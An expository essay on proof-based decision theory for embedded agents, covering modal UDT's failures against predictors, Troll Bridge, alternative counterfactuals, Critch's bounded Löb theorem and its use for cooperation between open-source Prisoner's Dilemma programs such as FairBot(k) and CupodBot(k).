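Modal UDT with a large enough n solves the evil problem for PA+5, but the stronger agent has an evil problem of its own. T loses because the problem depends on a calculation slightly too hard for it, so its rival may not be any better at making decisions. Given the result of the calculation, T could do equally well. It is also unclear which action T should have taken, since, as Fallenstein notes, the problem penalizes whichever one it takes. Evil problems show that no agent does best on every problem, but they don't identify a mistake in how modal UDT compares its own actions.

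### When the environment predicts the agent

Modal UDT has more serious difficulties when the world contains something that reasons about it. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem no longer runs the agent's code, but fills the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent will take only that box. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because PA easily proves what it does. Modal UDT never gets the million, by the following argument:

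1. Suppose PA proves that modal UDT takes only the closed box.
2. Then PA also proves that this proof exists, by D1, so it proves that the closed box is full.
3. PA therefore proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000.
4. This is the best outcome, so modal UDT takes both boxes.
5. PA has then proved something false, which is impossible if it is sound.

PA therefore has no proof that modal UDT takes one box, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. Giving modal UDT a stronger proof system, PA+n, doesn't help, because PA+n proves everything that PA does and the same argument applies. The agent can work out what the predictor did, and this ability prevents a favourable prediction.

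This is a form of the agent simulates predictor problem, in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent can work out the predictor's whole calculation, including what it put in the box. Once the agent treats the contents as settled, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. Even a weak predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't work out the prediction might have earned the $1 million. In the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the researchers working on the model admitted that they had no good account of such "slightly unfair" problems.

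LaVictoire and Herreshoff showed that no modal decision theory can avoid this kind of failure altogether. Consider two problems with the same two actions:

- In the first, the agent gets a good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes action 1.
- In the second, it gets a good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes action 2.

Each problem is trivial for an agent that always takes the required action. But a modal decision theory refers to the problem only inside boxes, and every boxed sentence is true at world 0, so the agent takes the same action there in both problems. PA proves only what holds at every world. If the agent takes action 1 at world 0, PA can't prove that it takes action 2 in the second problem, and if it takes action 2, PA can't prove that it takes action 1 in the first. WaitFairBot exploits a similar weakness by making cooperation depend on what an agent does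 at low worlds.

*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* shows that a predictor with a stronger proof system than the agent's cannot always predict the agent. This holds even for an "escalating" version of modal UDT that uses a stronger system for each successive proof search. In problems where PA+n predicts this version, an agent that always takes the same action can do better.

Two modal UDT agents can have the same difficulty with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both rank the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, from best to worst. If both search for proofs in PA and check cooperation before defection, their actions satisfy the same modalized equation, so PA proves that the actions are equal, and both agents cooperate. Now suppose that the second agent checks defection first instead.

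| World | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | D |
| 2 | D | C |
| 3 | C | C |
| 4 | C | D |
| 5 | C | D |

From world 4 onward, neither agent can prove that any of its actions leads to any particular payoff. Each falls back on the first action in its list, so the first agent cooperates, the second defects, and the first agent gets −1. A different order of checking is therefore enough to prevent mutual cooperation, and modal UDT can be exploited.

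In the discussion under *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev said that "Modal UDT is single player only". The other participant hoped that a good theory of individual choice would also cover games, and cited the results on FairBot and PrudentBot. But those programs follow rules their designers wrote for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Slepnev thought researchers should abandon the hope that game theory would follow from such a theory "for free".

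### Troll Bridge

Fair problems can also make modal UDT reason in a way that looks wrong. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents an example based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. In the simplest version, the agent gets

- 10 if it crosses and PA is consistent,
- −10 if it crosses and PA is inconsistent, and
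- 0 if it does not cross.

We assume that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe, and an agent that always crosses gets 10. Modal UDT with PA refuses to cross if it checks crossing before staying. It does so because PA proves that crossing leads to −10:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. (It never gets as far as −10 in its list, because PA proves that not crossing leads to 0.)
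3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. Vacuously, PA proves that crossing leads to 10. The agent checks this first, so it crosses, and PA can verify that it does. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it does not, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10.
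7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The chain of worlds gives the same result.

| World | PA is inconsistent (□⊥) | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | crosses | −10 |
| 1 | false | does not cross | 0 |
| 2 | false | does not cross | 0 |

The agent crosses only at world 0, which is also the only world where the troll blows up the bridge. So "If the agent crosses, it gets −10" holds at every world, and PA therefore proves it.

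This version is a fair problem, because the troll checks only the consistency of PA and nothing about the agent. Its definition has one kind of boxed sentence, □⊥, so Fallenstein's theorem applies with n = 1. Modal UDT with PA+1 can prove that the bridge is safe, and it crosses. But the troll is supposed to punish agents for faults in their own logic. If it checks the consistency of PA+1 instead, the agent with PA+1 refuses to cross for the same reason as before. As with evil problems, a stronger agent can solve the weaker agent's problem, but there is then a new problem that the stronger agent fails.

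The order in which the agent checks its actions makes a similar difference. With PA, an agent that checks staying first stays only at world 0, so it crosses the original bridge safely. But it refuses to cross if the troll checks the consistency of PA+1 instead. Demski responds similarly to the general objection that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, saying that one can change the troll to match the agent.

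### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. An agent that can't tell whether PA is consistent ought to be unsure what crossing would lead to, but this one reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He does not criticise it for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on proof and can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

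A commenter replied that the agent's reasoning sounds sane when rephrased. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then in effect proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The bridge therefore blows up, so the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reflects that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, so she decides against it. She should judge the move by what it makes possible, not by what it implies about her skill. After further discussion, Demski conceded that her inference can be sensible if she has an independent reason to think the move is bad, but is circular if the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly after making it. He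 could see the proof-based agent's reasoning as the sensible kind.

Another commenter defended the agent's apparent control over PA, arguing that the agent's source code implies it won't cross, so PA would be inconsistent if the agent crossed anyway. The commenter suggested that someone who finds this absurd may be unable to take seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. A third commenter thought that an observer who sees the agent start to cross should expect an explosion, but that the agent should not use the same inference to decide whether to cross.

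The refusal is harder to defend when the agent can weigh risks. Demski describes a second agent that assigns probabilities to sentences and gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. It usually takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. To keep its expectations well defined, it has its own chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

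Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Staying gets it 0, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if crossing provably leads to −10, then it does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, it proves that crossing leads to −10, so it stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference. Even if the explosion reduced utility by only 0.000001, the agent would refuse a safe crossing worth 10, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion and so sees no chance of the gain. Demski calls this an outright mistake, and that seems right. The agent would refuse even if it had started out almost sure that its logic was consistent, so excessive caution doesn't explain the refusal. According to Demski, the argument applies even to an agent that doesn't know every logical consequence of its beliefs,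 as long as it eventually finds and accepts this proof. An agent based on logical inductors might cross safely many times, then find the proof and never cross again.

Demski compares this with a problem for evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the action is evidence for. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. Evidential decision theory appears to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though not smoking wouldn't prevent cancer. Modal UDT likewise adds "I cross" to what it knows, as if it had observed itself crossing, and concludes that its logic is faulty.

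Some defenders of proof-based decision theory accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent and say that the problem is unfair. Others want the agent to stop thinking before it finds the harmful proof. Demski replies that the agent would need a way to know when to stop. The proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. He sees a dilemma in the chicken rule, which is needed to block spurious proofs but also allows the proof that keeps the agent off the bridge.

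### Replacing the conditional

All these agents evaluate an action a through the conditional A() = a → U() = u, which is true whenever the agent doesn't take a. The chicken rule limits the problems this causes without changing what the conditional means. Several proposals try to find a conditional closer to "if the agent took a, it would get u".

An early suggestion was to compare the lengths of proofs and treat a conditional as spurious if the easiest way to prove it was to prove that its "if" part is false. Slepnev replied under his 2011 post that one could alter a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, which would bring back the Löbian traps. Any guarantee would then depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs. According to Demski, Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to such proposals.

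Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* keeps the ordinary conditional and argues that it can play the part of causation. Let a stand for "the agent acts" and o for "the outcome is good", and let the agent act if and only if PA proves that acting leads to the good outcome:

a ↔ □(a → o).

The table shows what happens for four ways in which the outcome might depend on the action.

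| o is equivalent to | The agent's equation becomes | Does the agent act? | Is the outcome good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | a ↔ □⊤ | yes | yes |
| ⊥ | a ↔ □¬a | no | no |
| a | a ↔ □⊤ | yes | yes |
| ¬a | a ↔ □¬a | no | yes |

The agent gets the good outcome whenever that outcome is possible. Neither a nor o causes the other in the usual sense, since both are sentences about numbers, but the agent behaves as if it were bringing o about. A commenter objected to the name "logical causality" because the method can't answer questions like "What if π were 3?" The method finds good actions in suitable problems without explaining what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

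Fallenstein's *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015) asks whether an outside observer could use provability to answer that question. On this account, an action leads to an outcome if that is the only outcome PA proves for it. A problem is "fully informative" if every action leads to some outcome. In such a problem, the observer can call the agent's choice optimal if no other action leads to a better outcome. By this standard, modal UDT is optimal in every fully informative problem.

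Fallenstein then found a problem in which the standard itself gives the wrong answer. Action 2 always gives the second-best outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent won't take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. If PA is sound, any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA can't prove that it won't. A modal UDT agent that checks action 1 first takes it only at world 0, where every boxed sentence is true and action 1 gives the worst outcome. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome, and the agent takes action 2. The problem is fully informative, so the observer gets no warning and agrees with the agent's choice. The problem is not fair in the sense of the optimality theorem, because it mentions the agent's action inside a box. But the observer's standard was meant for evaluating the action itself, and the observer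 misjudges action 1 for the same reason the agent does.

*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) discusses a more modest approach, which treats an action as open until the agent works out whether it will take it. An action that is open to one agent may then be settled for another with more computing power, which makes it hard for either to judge the other's choices. Spurious proofs also remain a problem, since the agent may become sure that it won't take an action before properly evaluating it.

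An agent could avoid impossible suppositions by comparing altered versions of itself. In this approach, the world program takes an agent as its input, and an operator called "counterfactually doing" builds a new agent that makes a specified choice in a specified situation and otherwise behaves like the original. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent compares what the world program returns for a version that takes the five with what it returns for a version that takes the ten. These versions actually take those actions, so neither conditional is vacuous. PA proves that the results are 5 and 10, so the agent takes the ten.

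The operator resembles the intervention that causal decision theory uses, and it has the same weakness. If the world program contains the code of a copy, the operator changes the agent in the input but not the copy, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma the two defect against each other. The operator would give the right answer if the programmer made both players depend on the input, but the programmer would first have to find the copy, which a proof-based agent does for itself. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* argued that this is true of such interventions in general, because anyone who can locate every instance of the agent in the world has already solved the problem. The operator's inventor claimed only that it handles very simple decisions in which an agent proves things about itself, which it does.

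Demski prefers to give up the assumption that an agent's expectations must agree with what it can prove. In the discussion under *Troll Bridge*, he suggests that an agent should learn the consequences of its actions from cases in which it took them. An agent that had often crossed similar bridges safely could then expect 10 from crossing, even if it could prove that crossing leads to −10. A commenter worried that such an agent would ignore conclusive evidence. Demski replied that in any solution to Troll Bridge, the agent's expectations must sometimes disagree with what it can prove, because an agent whose expectations always agree with its proofs will refuse to cross.

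## What changes when proof search is limited

An unlimited FairBot would run forever against an opponent whose cooperation can't be proved, but a real program has to stop. FairBot(k) therefore considers only proofs of at most k symbols, and defects if none proves that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues call this program DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot(k). The limit counts symbols instead of lines because, as Critch points out, even a three-line proof is of little use if its first line is too long for any computer to store.

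Limiting the length of proofs can change what an agent does. FairBot(k) defects against CooperateBot if k is too small for even the obvious proof that CooperateBot cooperates. For two copies of FairBot(k), Löb's theorem is no longer enough to show that they cooperate, because it gives no limit on the length of the proof. Raising k doesn't obviously help, because k appears in the code of both programs and changing it changes the sentence they have to prove.

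### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch solved this problem by proving a version of Löb's theorem for a whole family of sentences p(k), one for each number k.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. Then, for some number k̂, the system proves that p(k) holds for every k greater than k̂.

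The proof system must meet four conditions:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols. PA in its usual form writes 5 as SSSSS0, so the number k alone would take more than k symbols. Critch uses binary numbers instead.
- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof has to write out a long expression only once.
- It can check its own proofs at a limited cost. If a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E.

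The function f grows fast enough if it eventually outgrows E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case any f that grows faster than log k is sufficient.

The proof follows Löb's argument while keeping count of the symbols:

1. Choose a function g that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) is much smaller than f(k).
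2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula ψ(k) that is provably equivalent, for every k, to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".
3. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Then the conditional in step 2 has a proof that is only slightly longer. The system can also prove, in at most E(g(k)) symbols, that the conditional's "if" part is true.
4. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k). For large k it has fewer than f(k) symbols, so p(k) holds by the theorem's assumption.
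5. Steps 3 and 4 show that, for large k, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. This is ψ(k) itself, so the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k.
6. That proof has a fixed length. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k symbols, so for large k, ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Therefore p(k) holds.

For two copies of FairBot(k), let p(k) be "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) be k. The system can use the program's code to prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, so the copies cooperate whenever k is above some threshold. The proof they need has a fixed-length part plus about log k symbols, so it easily fits within the limit when k is large.

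Most people expect the opposite. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. When he later presented the problem to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection, even after five minutes of small-group discussion.

The result extends to programs with different code and different limits. Critch calls an agent G-fair if it cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. The limit includes G(ℓ) because a proof about a longer program may need to be longer. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents cooperate once both their limits exceed some threshold.

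Because these programs halt, we can also ask about the order of events. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers that print their actions at the same moment. Once one of them has found its proof, nothing it prints can affect the other, so from a causal point of view it would do better to print D. But no program can defect against FairBot(k) while FairBot(k) cooperates, because FairBot(k) cooperates only with opponents that cooperate. If a program switched to D at the last moment, its opponent could read that switch in its code.

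Critch and colleagues show that some randomness doesn't prevent cooperation. Their probabilistic agent looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

### How large k has to be

Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, which depends partly on how much work it takes a system to check its own proofs. Critch and colleagues assume that this work is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues, who work with one fully specified system, prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This is enough for the theorem, because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is some power of log k. But the bound is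 not much use in practice, because the sixteenth power of log₂ k is larger than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The actual amount of work may be far lower than the bound.

Levine poses the general open question of how many symbols the shortest proof of P can need, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. He asks for an upper bound that is polynomial in k and the length of P, with explicit constants, for one standard system. The bound would first be used to find a specific value of k above which two copies of FairBot(k) cooperate. Levine refers to a "repaired" cooperation argument for this step but doesn't describe the repair. As a preliminary experiment, he suggests running bounded proof search in a weak system for two specific agents and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for a family of such pairs could show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the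 length of the agents' code.

Two of the ten open problems that Critch and colleagues list also concern proof length. One is to develop a version of GL that tracks how many symbols each □ needs. The other is to write a program that uses this logic to report the k needed for every search in a match.

Search time depends on the order in which the programs check candidate proofs, as well as on the length of the proof. With 100 printable characters, an alphabetical search may have to check 100ᵏ strings of length k alone. But the theorem doesn't depend on this order. If the programs checked the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a well-guided search could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, and they list implementing this as another open problem.

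### Proofs that make themselves true

CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is FairBot(k) with the two actions exchanged. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. With k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With k = 10⁹, the limit is about 200,000 pages of text, which is more than enough for such a proof, so CupodBot defects.

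CupodBot(k) defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, because the bounded Löb theorem gives a proof of defection. This happens even though CupodBot seems kinder than FairBot and never exploits anyone if its proof system is sound. Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions that are about to open their internal rules to one another. If two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, more openness could lead both to defect, so they should first adopt rules more like FairBot's.

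The same mechanism produces spurious proofs in programs that halt. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They give its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong for large k, and that DIMCID(k) then defects against every program:

1. Suppose there is a fairly short proof that DIMCID(k) defects.
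2. A false sentence implies anything, so a few more symbols give a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, its opponent defects".
3. DIMCID(k) finds this proof and defects.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that a short proof of defection would make itself true, so by the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID(k) defects.

This argument doesn't depend on the opponent. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent acts on a spurious proof. The mistake does no harm against CooperateBot, where defecting is the better choice. Against FairBot(k), it leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 0, although FairBot(k) would have cooperated with a program that provably cooperates. This settles another of the open problems, which was to determine the outcome of that match. It also shows that a length limit doesn't remove spurious proofs unless the limit is too small for the agent to find them.

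### Why failure is harder to prove than success

We can prove that a search succeeds by writing down the proof it finds and checking it, but proving that it fails requires ruling out every proof up to the limit. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that proving failure can take more symbols than the search allows. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

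1. Suppose that whenever a search up to k symbols fails, there is a proof of at most k symbols of what the program does as a result.
2. AntiBot can't find a proof that it defects, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false.
3. Its search therefore fails, and it defects.
4. By the assumption in line 1, there is a proof of at most k symbols that it defects.
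5. AntiBot would find that proof and cooperate, which contradicts line 3.

If p is "AntiBot defects", the program satisfies p ↔ ¬□ₖp, which is Gödel's equation with a limit on proof length. Unlike Gödel's sentence, which has no proof in PA, p can be proved by a finite check that the search fails, but every proof of p is longer than k symbols.

The limit on proof length matters when one program's cooperation depends on a failed search. CupodTrollBot(k) defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates. FairBot(k) is a different program, so CupodTrollBot(k) finds no such proof and cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot(k) needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search, which has the same limit, fails.

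Such a proof would come close to proving the system consistent. If the system could derive a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could derive the false sentence "FairBot(k) is CupodBot(k)" with a few more. Showing that this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols therefore rules out any contradiction up to roughly that length.

Let ¬□ₙ⊥ stand for "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". PA can't prove its full consistency, ¬□⊥, but it can prove ¬□ₙ⊥ for each particular n by a finite check. When proof search is limited, the length of the shortest such proof matters. According to Duclaux and colleagues, results by Friedman and Pudlák show that this proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. They know of no result that settles whether about n symbols are enough.

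Duclaux and colleagues call a match a "floor" if its outcome depends on whether an agent finds a true sentence within its search limit, and finding that sentence would settle this question about consistency. They work out both possible outcomes. The table compares three floors with the same matches between agents that search PA without a limit, whose outcomes we can calculate from the chain of worlds. Each outcome lists the first program's action first.

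| Match | If no short enough proof exists | If one exists | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot v. CupodTrollBot | D, C | C, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot v. FairBot | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot v. PrudentBot | D, D | C, C | D, D |

In this table, PrudentBot uses the same system for both checks. Unlimited agents get the first-column outcome in all three matches, because a different outcome would require a proof of full consistency, which PA doesn't have. Duclaux and colleagues also use the first column by default. The comparison with unlimited agents makes this a natural convention, but it isn't evidence that the short proofs are missing, since bounded consistency (¬□ₙ⊥) is provable and full consistency (¬□⊥) is not.

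Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues construct one that runs both checks with limit k and defects against CooperateBot. Whether it cooperates with FairBot(k) or with its own copy is still open, so it may lack the property that made PrudentBot attractive.

The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by checking in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues write that a bounded agent has no stronger system to move to, "only a larger budget". This is true of their programs, which all search in one system. A much larger limit for the second check would help in principle, because whenever a search fails, there is a proof that it fails. But it isn't clear why a bounded program couldn't also run its second check in PA+1. The consistency of PA is an axiom there, so ¬□ₙ⊥ follows for any n in about log n symbols. Like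 the unlimited PrudentBot, the program would then have to rely on a stronger system than the one it uses to predict cooperation.

### FairBot against its mirror image

Without a limit on proof length, the outcome of FairBot against CupodBot is easy to calculate. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that CupodBot does, and CupodBot cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot defects.

| World | FairBot | CupodBot |
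|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | D |
| 1 | D | C |
| 2 | D | C |

When FairBot plays CupodBot with unlimited proof search, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k) when k is large, but they could not prove it. The bounded Löb theorem doesn't apply, because neither program would make the statement it is trying to prove true by finding a proof of it.

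Critch and colleagues explain why a symmetry argument doesn't quite show that FairBot(k) defects while the other program cooperates. According to the argument, if exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, their actions should be opposite, and FairBot(k) can't be the one that cooperates with a defector. But exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a proof that a program cooperates may be shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image defects.

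Duclaux and colleagues remove this asymmetry by designing the proof system around it. They add two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. They include the axiom in both orders. They also choose the names that sentences use for programs so that exchanging the action symbols turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image. The argument then has four steps:

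1. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.
2. A program and its mirror image therefore succeed or fail together when they search for mirror-image sentences.
3. It follows that exchanging the actions in both programs exchanges the actions in the outcome. When a program plays its own mirror image, one of the two must cooperate and the other defect.
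4. FairBot(k) never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

This holds at every k, not just large ones, because no step requires a search to succeed.

In a system without this symmetry, soundness still rules out FairBot(k) cooperating while CupodBot(k) defects. That leaves two alternatives to the conjectured outcome. For mutual cooperation, FairBot(k) would have to prove in at most k symbols that CupodBot(k)'s search fails. For mutual defection, CupodBot(k) would have to prove the same about FairBot(k)'s search. Proofs that a search fails tend to be long, so the conjecture is plausible for ordinary systems too. But the result for the symmetric system doesn't depend on how long these proofs are, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a system where their length matters.

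The technique also doesn't settle matches between programs that are not mirror images. CIMCIC(k) cooperates if it proves that its cooperation implies its opponent's. It cooperates with its copy and with FairBot(k) when k is large, but Critch and colleagues left its match with CupodBot(k) open. Duclaux and colleagues reduce that match to two questions about whether particular proofs fit within the limit. Depending on the answers, both programs cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot(k) cooperates. These are the three outcomes Critch and colleagues could not rule out.

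Another open problem adds a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. An agent might first look for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach if it finds neither. The second search matters only if the first fails, and Critch and colleagues don't see how to apply the bounded Löb theorem in that case.

### Machine-checked proofs and simulated populations

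Errors like the one about DIMCID are a good reason to have a computer check these arguments. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They believe this is the first formalisation of open-source game theory with limits on proof length. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, which search for proofs without a limit.

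The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, and AI systems wrote most of them. About 96,000 lines prove that the system can check its own proofs with limited resources, which earlier work had assumed. A reader still has to trust both Lean and the logic library that the project builds on, as well as ten definitions that state what counts as a program, a proof and the length of a proof. The twelve programs in the main collection have 78 possible matches, including each program against itself. The formalisation determines the outcome of 69 and gives both possible outcomes for the other nine, all of which are floors. These are theorems about what the programs would do. Nobody ran the searches, because they would take far too long, so whether two FairBots can cooperate on an ordinary computer remains open.

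Duclaux and colleagues use the known outcomes to study which programs people would choose to submit. They consider eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot(k), CupodBot(k) and four that simulate their opponent against simple programs. One of these four, TitForTatBot, simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. When players can also choose a program at random, the equilibria form three separate groups, with 21 "extreme" equilibria as their corner points.

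| Group | Extreme equilibria | Probability that both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot(k) with probability at least 1/9. FairBot(k) is the only program that appears in all of these equilibria, because the other cooperative programs are exploitable without it. DefectBot can exploit CooperateBot, and another simulating program can exploit TitForTatBot.

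To see which equilibrium a population might reach, the researchers simulated 1,000 populations with random initial shares of the eight programs. A program's share grew when its average payoff exceeded the population's average. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955, FairBot(k), CooperateBot and TitForTatBot all survived, since any two of them cooperate with each other.

These figures assume that the short proofs in the floor cases don't exist. Two matches between the eight programs are floor cases, and both involve FairBot(k). If the proofs exist, both matches end in mutual cooperation, two more partially cooperative equilibria appear, and 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation. The remaining 41 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended, because FairBot(k) can spread through such a population only very slowly.

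The open question about proof length therefore makes little difference here. The choice of programs can have an effect of about the same size. When the researchers added CupodTrollBot and a similar program that defects only against FairBot(k), the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5% under the first assumption. The second troll cooperates even with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage over FairBot(k). Critch and colleagues had asked for general conditions under which a population containing FairBots comes to reward cooperation that is easy to verify. Simulations of a few hand-picked programs suggest that this can happen but don't establish the general conditions for it.

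### Simulation instead of proof

Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, as long as the chain of simulations eventually ends. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot ends it by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent plays against it and copies that move.

When two of these programs meet, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends after 1/ε levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that action, and so on up to the top. Both programs therefore cooperate, and this argument does not require Löb's theorem.

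We can check that an opponent has no reason to do otherwise. Suppose it cooperates with probability p, independently in the simulation and in the real match. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself, so the opponent's expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

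If ε is less than 2/3, the payoff is highest when p = 1, where it is 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. Unlike FairBot(k), they are slightly exploitable, since each cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

Simulation also handles a failed search without needing a short proof that the search fails. Against CupodTrollBot(k), the ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent's search to the end, finds that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates too. But running the whole search takes an enormous amount of time if the opponent checks every string of up to k symbols.

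Whether proof or simulation takes less computation depends on the opponent. Critch and colleagues cite Oesterheld's argument that simulation takes less, but reply that proof can be faster if the program first tries self-fulfilling hypotheses, since one short proof can then replace a long chain of simulations. Levine reports that supporters of simulation also consider it more robust and easier to understand. He adds that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have characterised the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach.

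Designers don't all have to choose the same method, because the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent, also cooperates with proof-based FairBots. A proof-based program can reason about what a simulator will do, and a simulator can run a proof-based program as long as that program halts.

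## What the simplification gains, and whether its puzzles are artefacts

Limits on proof length change the outcome of some matches, but two FairBots still cooperate and agents still find spurious proofs. The model is also unrealistic in that its agents know the world completely, read each other's code perfectly and never face chance events. A sceptic could say that these assumptions produce the five-and-ten problem, and that it has nothing to do with agents like Emmy. The argument for the model is that the same assumptions rule out most other explanations of the failure.

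### Removing ignorance

The agent in the five-and-ten problem has the complete code of the world and of itself, its proof system is sound, and nothing happens by chance. Poor evidence, misjudged probabilities and bad luck therefore can't explain why it chooses badly. With the same information, Alexei would compute f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10 and take the ten. The embedded agent differs from him in that its own action is one of the facts it reasons about.

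Demski and Garrabrant defend the example because it shows that we are confused about what the consequences of an action are, even for an agent that knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They don't expect future machines to get into trouble by inferring their own actions.

This argument shows that an embedded agent can fail even with complete information, but not that every one will. With the same information, an agent that takes the five unless it can prove that the ten is better gets 10, so the decision rule matters too.

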